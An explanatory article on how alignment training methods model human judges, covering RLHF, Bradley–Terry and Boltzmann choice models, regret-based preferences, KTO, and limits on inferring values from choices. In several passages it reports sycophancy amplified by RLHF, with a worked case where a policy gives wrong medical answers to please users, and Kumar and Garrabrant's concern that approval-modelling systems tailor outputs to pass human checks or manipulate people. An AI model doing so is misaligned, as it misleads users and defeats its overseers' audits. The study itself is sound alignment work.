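# Explicit, learned and emergent models of humans in alignment training methods

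## What counts as a model of humans in a training method?

Developers of AI systems often want behavior that nobody can specify in code, such as giving helpful answers. Most people can still say which of two answers they prefer. Many alignment training methods, which aim to make a system act as its developers and users intend, therefore start from human judgments. Such a method has to carry some information about the people judging. That information can be a formula in the training code, a neural network fitted to people's verdicts, or something the trained system works out because training rewards it for pleasing its judges. A "human model" is any part of a training method or trained system that carries information about how people judge, choose or think.

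### The RLHF pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best known of these methods, mostly because OpenAI trained ChatGPT with it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions instead of just continuing text. They then collect comparisons, in which the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person marks the better one, and train a second network, the reward model, to give the marked answers higher scores. Finally, they train the language model, now called the "policy", on fresh prompts. The reward model scores its answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established this procedure, training the reward model used about 33,000 prompts and the last step used 31,000.

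People give their verdicts only in the middle step. In the last one the reward model stands in for them, and its scores become a poor guide once the policy produces answers unlike any that the raters saw. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a cost for moving far from the starting policy. The policy is then the solution to

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

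where *x* is the prompt, *y* an answer, *r* the reward model's score, π the policy in training and π_ref the policy as it stood before. KL divergence measures how far two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. The number β sets the price of the difference. The ideal solution, which Lambert derives, takes each answer's starting probability, multiplies it by exp(*r*/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A large β holds the policy near where it began, and a small β lets the reward dominate.

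Most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty of this sort in 2026, though RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics, without using human judgments directly.

### A medicine example

In a hypothetical case, a user asks about a medicine in a way that hints at a false belief about it. The policy can give answer A, which is correct and hedged, or answer B, which is confident, agrees with the user and is wrong. Raters who see both prefer B 60 percent of the time.

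The reward model turns that 60 percent into scores, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one answer is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. B must therefore outscore A by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Suppose the starting policy gives A and B equally often. With β at 1, training raises B's share to 60 percent, matching the raters' split. With β at 0.1, the odds of B over A become exp(4.05), or about 58 to 1. The trained policy then gives the wrong answer 98 percent of the time, even though nothing in the pipeline has malfunctioned.

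The result also depends on the starting policy. If that policy gives B once in a thousand tries, the same β of 0.1 raises B only to about 5 percent. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves this more generally for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth. The change in how often a policy is sycophantic scales with the product of the starting probabilities of sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers. The change is therefore small for a policy that already answers correctly whatever the user hints.

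The 60 percent is invented, but measured figures are close to it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an automated grader to rate how much the answers in existing comparison datasets validated the user. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent; the rest were ties. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer was preferred 59 percent of the time. Votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models, yield the same share.

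Much of this lean toward agreement is harmless, since users are often right and the effect was often largest where agreement was appropriate. The lean also varies between groups of raters. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while raters in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, favored the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points.

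An older experiment is closer to the medicine case. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had a model write convincing agreement with each of 266 misconceptions and compared these replies with corrections. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction that also explained the error usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower in 45 percent of cases. Crowdworkers without internet access also mostly chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Each agreeing reply was the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts, so the percentages do not carry over to ordinary conversations. The results do suggest that A does badly partly because it gives a true answer without explaining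 it.

### Where the three kinds sit

The explicit choice model is in the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes. Here it is the Bradley–Terry rule, and the whole loss is one line in Lambert's sample code. The rule contains only an assumption about how a difference in scores turns into a choice, which makes 60 percent correspond to a score gap of 0.41. It holds no information about medicines or what raters find attractive.

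The reward model's weights encode what raters find attractive. Developers usually build this model from a copy of the instruction-tuned language model, adding a small layer that converts the last internal state into a single number. Fitting it to the comparisons adjusts the weights until B scores above A. The adjusted weights give higher scores to confidence, agreement, or some other feature that tends to accompany those two. Nobody specified this preference explicitly, and the 0.41 gap between the scores does not show which feature produced it.

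Emergent judge modeling takes place in the policy's own weights. The term covers information about its judges that a policy acquires or uses because training rewards satisfying them. The policy receives only scores, but scores that keep favoring agreeable answers carry information about people who like agreement. A trained policy might give answer B through something like habit, a learned link between prompts of this sort and agreeable replies, or it might represent what the judge rewards and use that to choose its answer. The difference is one of degree, since even the habit partly reflects the raters' preferences. Both policies give the same answer to the original question, but if the new judge checks facts, a policy with a usable representation of its judge could switch to A, while one relying on habit would still give B.

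These categories are a way to organize the methods, not an established taxonomy, and some methods fit more than one. The reward model and the policy both begin as language models trained on text that people wrote, so both contain information about people that did not come from preference comparisons. Some designs mix a stated formula with learned content. The LessWrong post *training human models is an unsolved problem* describes the easiest kind of value learning as starting from a pre-written model of a person, with one part for beliefs and another for values, and tuning its parameters on data. Other designs merge the judge with the policy. In *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026), a single network both writes research reports and evaluates them, so training it to evaluate also changes the representations it uses to write.

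Written instructions to an automated judge are another mixed case. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model for grading rubrics built around values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. One rubric rewarded answers that "treat the user as the authority on their own situation". Anyone can read that sentence, as they could a formula, but its effect in training depends on how the judge's network interprets it. The researchers picked 20 values likely to favor sycophancy and trained a small model with rubrics for each. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 percent under rubrics that stressed the value and 36.9 percent under rubrics that stressed its opposite. The gap was small, but agreement was higher under the rubrics that stressed the value in all 20 cases.

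### Why a human model might be a hazard

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argued for caution about putting human models into artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's. By human models they meant models based on expressions of human values, such as stated preferences, observed behavior or approval, or on the processes that generate those expressions. They also included attempts to imitate other aspects of human thought. Their argument depends on distinguishing people's actual preferences, which are what they would want on reflection, from procedures for evaluating those preferences, such as approval after a quick look. Human models capture the procedures. In the medicine example, the raters presumably want correct information about medicines, but their verdicts still favor B.

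Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is a city that wants an AGI to design its mass transit system. Engineers test the AGI on invented city data, then on stranger data, and it produces sensible-looking designs with metrics and supporting arguments. In Kumar and Garrabrant's view, whether the engineers should now trust it with the real city depends on how it arrived at those designs. If it knows about transit and little about people, a design that looks good to the engineers is decent evidence of a good design. If it also models what people approve of, the design may look good because the AGI fitted it to their approval. Human judgment is then a less independent check, because the AGI's outputs already share information with the process that checks them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares from past test papers, whose rising score becomes a weaker and weaker sign of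 knowing the subject.

The same thing would happen in the medicine case. A company worried about its trained policy might show a fresh panel of raters the policy's answers next to the hedged alternative. The panel would prefer B 60 percent of the time, so the policy would pass. A pharmacist checking its answers against a reference book would fail it, because nothing in the training drew on the book.

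Avoiding human models would not make the audit fully independent. Engineers who reject bad-looking designs and adjust the system until the designs look right are also selecting for whatever gets past them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts once per round of debugging rather than at every step of optimization. They also worry that a bug, such as a wrong sign in the objective, can make a system fail in worse ways if it knows human preferences well, and that knowledge of human psychology makes manipulation easier.

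The post contains no experiments, but Shapira and colleagues have since tested something close to its central claim. They took questions on which the user had suggested a wrong answer, wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. They then sampled several answers from a policy and kept the one that scored best. Sampling more answers made the selected one sycophantic more often on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less often on the rest. Optimizing against a model of human judgment therefore did harm only where that judgment diverged from the truth, which is the condition Kumar and Garrabrant attached to their own argument.

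They also concede that human models are hard to do without. A transit system is for people, so the task can hardly be stated without referring to them. Even abstract tasks such as puzzles reveal a little about the people who designed them. A system that knew nothing of what people want would be hard to use well, and one that learns under close human supervision will pick up facts about its supervisors. They do not call their case for avoiding human models decisive, but they ask for more research on systems without them. Some later proposals would deliberately withhold information about people from a system.

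### Tests for audit and removal

Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind an audit of a system's outputs. To audit the human model itself, an auditor first has to locate the line of code, the network or the pattern of internal activity that carries the information. The auditor then checks whether a person can read the model well enough to say in advance what it implies for a new case, for example whether B would still outscore A if someone rewrote B with A's hedges.

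The next step is to check whether people choose as the model implies. When the model is inside a policy, researchers can do part of this check by intervening on the part of the policy suspected of containing it and seeing whether behavior changes as their interpretation predicts.

Checking a human model against people's verdicts assumes that those verdicts express something stable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that they often don't, because people answer questions on which they have no opinion or make up a preference on the spot. In two RLHF datasets, they found systematic inconsistency, which does not average out as random error would. Dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. A human model can therefore closely match the recorded verdicts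 and still misrepresent what people want.

Removal is a separate test. A human model has been removed only if it is taken out and nothing else in the system takes over its function, so deletion alone is not enough. Developers can delete an RLHF reward model once training ends, because the finished policy runs without it. But users who hint at the false belief about the medicine will still get answer B 98 percent of the time, because training has already built the raters' preference into the policy's weights.

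## What do Boltzmann and Bradley–Terry models say about how people choose?

The explicit choice model is the smallest model of humans in an RLHF pipeline, and the only one a person can read in full. It is a formula that converts the rewards of a set of options into the probability that a person picks each one. Most methods that learn from human judgments use a version of this formula, so they share its assumptions about people.

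### The two formulas

In a Boltzmann model, a person facing a set of options *C* picks option *i* with probability

$$P(i\mid C)=\frac{\exp(k\,r_i)}{\sum_{j\in C}\exp(k\,r_j)}$$

where *r*ᵢ is the reward of option *i* and *k* is the rationality parameter, which sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Most papers write *k* as β, the letter that also stands for the price of the KL penalty. The name comes from physics, where the same expression gives the probability that a system at a certain temperature is in each of its possible states.

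Suppose three options have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With *k* at 1, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the probability that the person picks each option, about 67, 24 and 9 percent. With *k* at 2, the probabilities are about 87, 12 and 2 percent. With *k* at 0, the person picks at random, and as *k* grows, the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. Doubling *k* has the same effect as doubling every reward, so choices alone cannot show whether a person is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones. RLHF reward models therefore usually keep *k* at 1.

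The Bradley–Terry model covers pairs. It gives each item a positive strength *p*, and a judge prefers A to B with probability *p*_A/(*p*_A + *p*_B). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score turns this into Boltzmann choice between two options with *k* at 1. As Lambert sets out, dividing the top and bottom by exp(*r*_A) then leaves only the difference between the scores:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

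Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half when the scores are equal.

The score gap of 0.41 in the medicine example comes from fitting this curve to the votes, 60 percent of which favor the wrong answer B over the correct answer A. Training makes those votes as probable as possible by minimizing −0.6 ln σ(*d*) − 0.4 ln(1 − σ(*d*)) over the gap *d*. The slope of this expression is σ(*d*) − 0.6, so the minimum is where σ(*d*) = 0.6, which gives *d* = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The loss there is 0.673, barely below the 0.693 of a coin flip, because knowing that 60 percent of votes favor B barely helps predict any single vote.

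### Random noise behind the curve

The logistic curve can be derived from a model of noisy judgment. Each time a person looks at an option, they perceive its true score plus a random error, and they pick the option with the highest perceived score. Economists call this a random utility model. The choice probabilities depend on how the errors are distributed. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the result is the Boltzmann formula. The Gumbel distribution is a bell curve with a long right tail, in which the chance of an error below *x* is exp(−e⁻ˣ).

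With two options and a score gap of *d* in A's favor, A wins whenever B's error is smaller than A's error plus *d*. Averaging over A's error *x*, and then substituting *u* = e⁻ˣ, gives

$$P(A\succ B)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{-x}\,e^{-e^{-x}}\,e^{-e^{-(x+d)}}\,dx=\int_0^{\infty}e^{-u(1+e^{-d})}\,du=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

The same steps with more options yield the full Boltzmann formula, and shrinking the errors by a factor of *k* restores the rationality parameter. Gumbel noise is mostly a convenient choice, since normally distributed errors would give a very similar curve, the probit, but without such a simple formula. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats Bradley–Terry as a special case of a broader model, in which each answer has a distribution of possible scores. That distribution can have two peaks, for an answer that some raters love and others hate,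 while a Gumbel curve of fixed shape has only one.

The derivation doesn't specify where the noise comes from. In the medicine case, every rater might waver from day to day and choose B 60 percent of the time, or 60 percent of raters might always prefer B and the rest always prefer A. With one vote from each rater, the two situations produce the same data and the same gap of 0.41.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the Boltzmann formula another way, without explaining why people make errors. It starts from a person whose choices fall, on average, a fixed amount short of the best reward. Many patterns of choice fit that description, and the Boltzmann formula is the one with maximum entropy, meaning that it adds the fewest further assumptions. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, setting *k* at 1 describes someone who falls 0.42 short of the best on average,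 and setting it at 2 reduces the shortfall to 0.15. On this view, the formula is a default for modelers who know little about how people decide, which is a weaker reason to trust it than evidence about people would be.

### From paired comparisons to RLHF

Bradley and Terry published their model in 1952, in a statistics paper on ranking items from paired comparisons. The psychologist Roger Shepard used the many-option rule in 1957, and Duncan Luce built a theory of individual choice on it in 1959, so it is also called the Luce–Shepard choice rule. The Elo system for rating chess players is based on the same idea. B's lead over A in the medicine example would be about 70 Elo points.

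Economists developed the formula in parallel. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) traces a line from Daniel McFadden's 1974 logit model, through models of people who make a series of decisions over time, to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in 2008. This last method infers a reward function from demonstrations. In economic terms, an RLHF reward model is a binary logit whose alternatives are pieces of text.

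The formula entered modern RLHF through Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained simulated robots and players of Atari video games without giving them a reward function. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked the one that better fitted a short description of the task. A neural network assigned a reward to every moment of a clip. The probability of preferring clip 1 was then

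$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{\exp(R_1)}{\exp(R_1)+\exp(R_2)}$$

where *R* is the sum of the predicted rewards over the clip. Adding the rewards without weights treats the rater as indifferent to when things happen within the clip, as Christiano and colleagues point out.

They also changed the formula where they thought it misdescribed people. Bradley–Terry predicts that the error rate approaches zero as the gap between two clips grows, but a distracted rater can press the wrong button however obvious the answer is. They therefore assumed a 10 percent chance that the rater answers at random, so the predicted error rate never falls below 5 percent. The standard loss for language models has no such term, and it has no sum over moments because the reward model gives one score to the whole answer. In September 2026 Lambert still described this Bradley–Terry version as the most common kind of reward model.

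### What the formula implies about people

In the model, each answer to a prompt has a single score, whatever the rater compares it with, so the model can predict comparisons that nobody has made. Suppose a third answer, C, corrects the user's false belief about the medicine and explains the error, and 60 percent of raters prefer it to B. C then leads B by 0.41 and B leads A by 0.41, so C must lead A by 0.81, which means 69 percent of raters should prefer C to A. If the real figure were 50 percent, no set of three scores could fit all the votes.

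Adding up gaps in this way also rules out cycles. A rater might prefer answer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its warmth, and C to A for its brevity. Such cycles do occur in human preferences, and Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, say this kind of shift between attributes usually causes them. They also describe Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use scores. It searches for a policy whose answers win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other policy, a goal that still makes sense when preferences are cyclic.

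Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change them. A reward model fitted to comparisons can therefore rank two answers without indicating whether either is good. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes this as a practical problem, because developers who want to discard bad answers have no natural threshold to apply.

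Under these models, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. With rewards of 2 and 1 and *k* at 1, a person picks the better option *e* times, or about 2.7 times, as often as the other. This gives odd results when options are near-duplicates. Suppose 40 percent of raters choose answer A and 60 percent choose B. If a light paraphrase of B with the same score is added, the odds become 1 to 1.5 to 1.5, and A's share falls to 25 percent. But if the 40 percent chose A because it was correct, adding a second wrong answer should not change their choice. The assumption has no effect within a single pairwise comparison, but it does affect rankings. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, treats a rater as choosing the best of all the answers, then the best of those left, and so on. For rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the chance of a fully correct ranking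 is 0.67 times 0.73, or about 49 percent.

In these models, how often people err depends only on the gap between the two options' scores. The models predict that a person picks the worse option 27 percent of the time when the gap is 1, 5 percent when it is 3 and 0.7 percent when it is 5. The formula doesn't account for comparisons that are hard for other reasons. If a long technical answer contains a wrong dose and half the raters miss it, the fitted gap will be close to zero, as it would be for two equally good answers.

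In these models, all raters share one scale. Suppose half of them favor one answer by a score gap of 2 and the other half favor the other answer by the same amount. The pooled vote is evenly split, so both answers get the same score, as if every rater were indifferent. Rawat argues that a pooled reward model is a hidden voting rule, whose result depends on who voted and on which pairs, and that calling its output "human preference" conceals this. Collecting more pairwise votes would not reveal the two groups. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that such votes cannot show how many types of rater there are or what each type wants, and that learning this requires rankings of at least three answers.

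### Reading other behavior as choice

People reveal what they want in many ways besides comparing pairs of options. Jeon and colleagues showed that the Boltzmann formula can cover most of them if a designer specifies the set of options the person was choosing from, which is often implicit, and a "grounding", a rule that translates each option into robot behavior. The grounding is needed because the reward function can only score behavior. They called any feedback that fits this description a reward-rational choice.

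| Feedback | Options the person chose among | Behavior that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviors on display | The behavior itself |
| Demonstration | Every behavior the person could have demonstrated | The behavior itself |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's path, smoothly bent to fit the push |
| Off switch | Pressing it or leaving it alone | Stopping there for the remaining time, or carrying on |
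| Spoken instruction | Every instruction the person could have given | An average over all behaviors that fit the words |
| Praise or punishment | Praise, punishment | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |

The off switch shows how the inference works. Suppose a robot thinks its current path is equally likely to be harmless, with a reward of 1, or to break a vase, with a reward of −2, and that stopping is worth 0. With *k* at 1, a person would press the switch 27 percent of the time if the path is harmless and 88 percent of the time if it would break a vase. A press therefore stops the robot and, by Bayes' rule, also raises its estimate of the probability that the path would break a vase from 50 to 77 percent. If the person later gives a demonstration, the robot multiplies in the probability of that choice as well, so a single estimate of the reward can draw on every kind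 of feedback.

The Boltzmann formula also supports inferences that a literal reading would miss. A robot that stands still has obeyed the instruction "do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still could have asked for that. The formula includes this unused instruction in its denominator. The type of feedback a person chooses is also informative. Someone who hits the off switch has also decided against a gentle push, which suggests that the robot's path was beyond correcting. Jeon and colleagues call this choice between types of feedback the meta-choice.

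All of this depends on the designer's guess about which options the person had. A comparison shows both options on the screen, but a demonstration doesn't reveal the alternatives the person passed over. If someone steers a robot arm clumsily around a table because the controls allow nothing better, a model that counts every possible path as an option will treat the clumsiness as a preference. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk and warn that a robot with a wrong model of people might infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand. The framework replaces many separate models of feedback with one equation, but many of its assumptions about people are now in the list of options, so an auditor has to check that list as well as the equation.

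### Regret in place of reward

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) keeps the Boltzmann formula but changes its input. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people respond to the total reward collected during a clip. The 2022 paper proposes that they respond to the quality of the decisions instead. In one of its examples, a car in the first clip speeds toward a brick wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In the second clip, a car escapes a crash but scrapes the wall. The scrape lowers the reward and the approach has not yet done so, so the summed-reward model favors the first clip, though most viewers would presumably favor the second.

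Their measure is regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behavior. When actions have predictable results it equals

$$\mathrm{regret}=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\big(R+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

where *R* is the reward collected during the clip and *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward that anyone could still collect from situation *s*. The probability of preferring clip 1 is the logistic function of clip 2's regret minus clip 1's. Suppose a van pays 1 for each step and starts four steps from its goal. Two steps toward the goal cost 2 and leave 2 to pay, for a regret of zero. Two steps away also cost 2 but leave 6 to pay, for a regret of 4. The summed-reward model predicts an even split between these clips, while the regret model predicts that 98 percent of people prefer the first.

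Knox and colleagues tested both models on people. They taught workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a delivery game, with rewards expressed in dollars, and collected 1,812 preferences between clips from the 50 who understood it. The regret model predicted held-out preferences with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving the choice people actually made a probability of roughly 57, 54 and 50 percent, so both models leave most of the variation unexplained. With plenty of data, the rewards learned under either model led to near-optimal driving, but with less data, those learned under the regret model did so more often.

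Under the summed-reward model, preferences also do not always determine the best behavior. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, so the best plan is to reach the goal quickly. Adding 2 to each step's reward makes wandering forever the best plan but changes no predicted preference between clips of equal length, so even unlimited comparisons of such clips could not distinguish the two reward functions. Knox and colleagues proved that preferences based on regret always determine the best behavior. However, the regret model assumes that people can recognize good decisions, which is doubtful for tasks beyond their expertise.

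The regret and summed-reward models make the same predictions when two clips start in the same situation, have predictable results and run to the end of the task. Two complete chatbot answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends there. The models would differ in longer conversations, where an answer can please the user now but leave them in a worse position for their next request.

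### Gains and losses in KTO

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took their model of people from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe choices under risk. People in this theory judge an outcome *z* against a reference point *z*₀, and feel losses more keenly than gains. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiments with monetary gambles gave a value function whose median version is

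$$v(z)=\begin{cases}(z-z_0)^{0.88} & z\ge z_0\\[2pt]-2.25\,(z_0-z)^{0.88} & z<z_0\end{cases}$$

Winning 100 dollars is then worth about 58 units, and losing 100 dollars about −129.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) doesn't need pairs of answers. Each training example is one answer labeled good or bad, for instance by a user's thumbs-up. Let *z* be the logarithm of how much more likely the policy in training is to give the answer than the starting policy was. The reference point *z*₀ is in principle the average of *z* over the policy's own answers. Generating those answers is slow, so in practice KTO uses a rougher average, over training answers paired with the wrong prompts from the same small batch. Training raises the value of each example, which is σ(*b*(*z* − *z*₀)) for a good answer and σ(*b*(*z*₀ − *z*)) for a bad one, where *b* sets how quickly the value levels off. Examples far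 from the reference point have little influence, which protects the policy from mislabeled data but can make it neglect hard cases.

KTO drops much of prospect theory. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function with the logistic curve because it is more stable in training, and they left out misjudged probabilities because users never see the full range of answers a model might give. KTO represents loss aversion with two adjustable weights, but both are 1 by default, which turns it off. On most benchmarks, the best settings gave gains slightly more total weight than losses, the reverse of what Kahneman and Tversky found in people. KTO keeps a reference point and a curve that flattens in both directions, but it applies them to a ratio of probabilities that raters don't perceive. It also assigns no probabilities to people's choices, so a record of choices cannot test it directly,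 the way it can test a Bradley–Terry model.

KTO works well as a training method. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared it with DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons under the Bradley–Terry rule. For KTO, they split each pair into one good and one bad example, so in the medicine case answer A would count as bad 60 times in 100, even for raters who thought both answers acceptable. KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one experiment it raised the score on a set of school mathematics problems from 40 to 53.5 percent, and removing the reference point reduced that gain by 4 points. The method has stayed in use, for example in *MR-Align* (2025), which trains reasoning models to be more factual.

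Those results are weak evidence that people judge answers as prospect theory describes. Scores on mathematics problems measure the trained policy's ability, which a loss function can improve for reasons unrelated to psychology. Ethayarajh and colleagues are also cautious. They call losses of this family "human-aware" by analogy with software that suits its hardware, and they conclude that none of these losses is best for every setting.

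## Can a stated choice model be tested against real people and corrected?

Developers can test a choice model directly by comparing its predictions with records of people's choices. Those records are much weaker evidence that the rewards developers infer through the model match what people want, because a wrong account of someone's goals can still predict their choices perfectly if it is paired with a compensating account of their errors.

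### Cycles and context effects

In the medicine example, suppose 60 percent of raters prefer answer C, which explains the user's error, to the wrong answer B, and 60 percent prefer B to the hedged answer A. Bradley–Terry then predicts that 69 percent will prefer C to A, which can be tested. A result of 63 percent would show that the logistic curve is wrong, though a model with one score per answer might still fit with a different curve. A result of 55 percent would rule out Bradley–Terry and every other model that gives each answer one score and adds independent noise of the same kind to every answer. In these models, the chance of winning depends only on the score gap and rises with it. C leads A by more than it leads B, so C should beat A at least 60 percent of the time. Statisticians call this condition strong stochastic transitivity.

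*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) ran this kind of test on pairwise choices made by language models rather than people. Every combination of model and dataset violated the condition significantly (p < 0.01). Neither sampling error nor biases from the prompt, such as the order of the options, explained the violations. The result matters for pipelines in which a language model replaces human raters, since developers often fit the same formula to its verdicts.

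*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) cites a 2021 comparison by Orsini and colleagues, which found observable differences between human data and data simulated from the standard formulas. Context is one source of such differences. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and another in which the order of the questions changed how people described their own values. The Bradley–Terry model has no term for either effect.

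Some context effects are easy to correct. Suppose raters choose A over B 60 percent of the time when A appears first and 50 percent when it appears second. If we add a constant *b* to the score of whichever answer comes first, then σ(*d* + *b*) = 0.6 and σ(*d* − *b*) = 0.5, where *d* is A's advantage over B without the order effect. Solving these gives about 0.2 for both *d* and *b*.

Fitting cycles requires a bigger change. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a model that gives each answer a vector, or list of numbers, instead of a single score. The model then scores pairs of answers, and a pair's score changes sign when the two answers swap places. In a simple version with two numbers per answer, each answer is an arrow of length 1 on a flat surface, and a pair's score is the sine of the angle from one arrow to the other. If three arrows point 120 degrees apart, each beats the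 next by 0.87, which the logistic function turns into a 70 percent chance of being preferred. This model can fit a cycle, but a cycle has no best answer to train a policy toward.

### Disagreement between raters

A single score per answer also has to average over raters who want different things. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data, for example, two groups of raters leaned in opposite directions on whether answers should agree with users' invalid claims.

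Developers could fit a separate model to each group if they knew who belonged to which, but they can't learn this from pairwise votes. For example, in one population, half of the raters might rank three answers C, A, B, and the other half B, A, C. In another, half might rank them A, C, B, and the other half B, C, A. Every pairwise vote splits evenly in both populations. Yet a developer looking for a compromise should pick everyone's middle choice, which is A in the first population and C in the second.

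The failure occurs because there are more unknowns than measurements. Three answers can be ranked in six orders, and the shares of raters who hold each order must sum to one, which leaves five independent unknowns. Comparing the answers in pairs gives only three measurements. If raters are consistent, their full rankings of the three answers show the shares directly. Inconsistent raters add noise, so real data would need more rankings and a model of that noise.

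Raheja and Pochhi mention Expectation-Maximization DPO, which explicitly models a mixture of rater types. Expectation-maximization alternates between estimating how likely each rater is to belong to each type and refitting the model of each type using those estimates. Even with a perfect fit, developers would still have to decide how much weight to give each type.

### Goals and errors behind the same choice

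A formula that fits every vote can still leave people's values open. Suppose a rater picks one option over another 73 percent of the time. The logistic function gives 73 percent when its input is 1, and many accounts of the rater produce that input:

| Account of the rater | Rationality parameter | Real score gap | Bias toward the chosen option | Input to the logistic function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
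| Careless, with a clear preference | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Careful, with a mild preference | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Drawn to a confident tone, against their own preference | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Tends to pick what they like less | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The careless and the careful rater agree on which option is better, but the other two accounts give opposite answers. An experimenter could rewrite answers in different tones to measure how much a confident tone adds to an answer's chances of being chosen, as with the constant for display order. Everyone accepts that appearing first doesn't make an answer better, so the display-order constant is an error. A constant for confidence could be a bias or could reflect something raters value, and the votes would be the same either way.

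Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which captures what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into behavior and contains all of the person's skill, biases and lapses. An observer sees only the behavior, π, and a planner and reward function are compatible with it if *p*(*R*) = π. Every reward function is part of some compatible pair, because there is always a planner that turns it into π. Their proof assumes the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching the person for longer can't help.

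They combine this with an earlier theorem about acting without knowing the reward function. Whatever an AI system does on the person's behalf, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall. The person's behavior doesn't rule out any reward function, so the system can't rule out this one.

Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that this rule, known as Occam's razor, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Any compatible pair can generate the person's behavior, so no pair can be much simpler than the behavior itself. Three absurd pairs come close to that minimum:

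- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the behavior regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each thing they actually do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the highest reward on offer.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for each thing they actually do, and always takes the lowest reward on offer.

A programmer who already had a description of the behavior could write any of these with a few more lines of code. The programmer could also take a sensible account, reverse the sign of the person's true reward function, and use a planner that reverses it back, which would add almost nothing to the program's length. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish someone's values from their exact opposite.

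Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that they only conjecture that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a sensible account would have to state the exact strength of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to shift prices more for chocolate than for wine, and the account would have to explain why. It would also have to settle what counts as irrational, although cultures differ on this and individuals change their minds. The results also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity, because someone could invent one in which the sensible account is a single symbol. The sign reversal doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is more worrying because a system that maximized the opposite of someone's values would do more harm than one that modeled them as wanting nothing.

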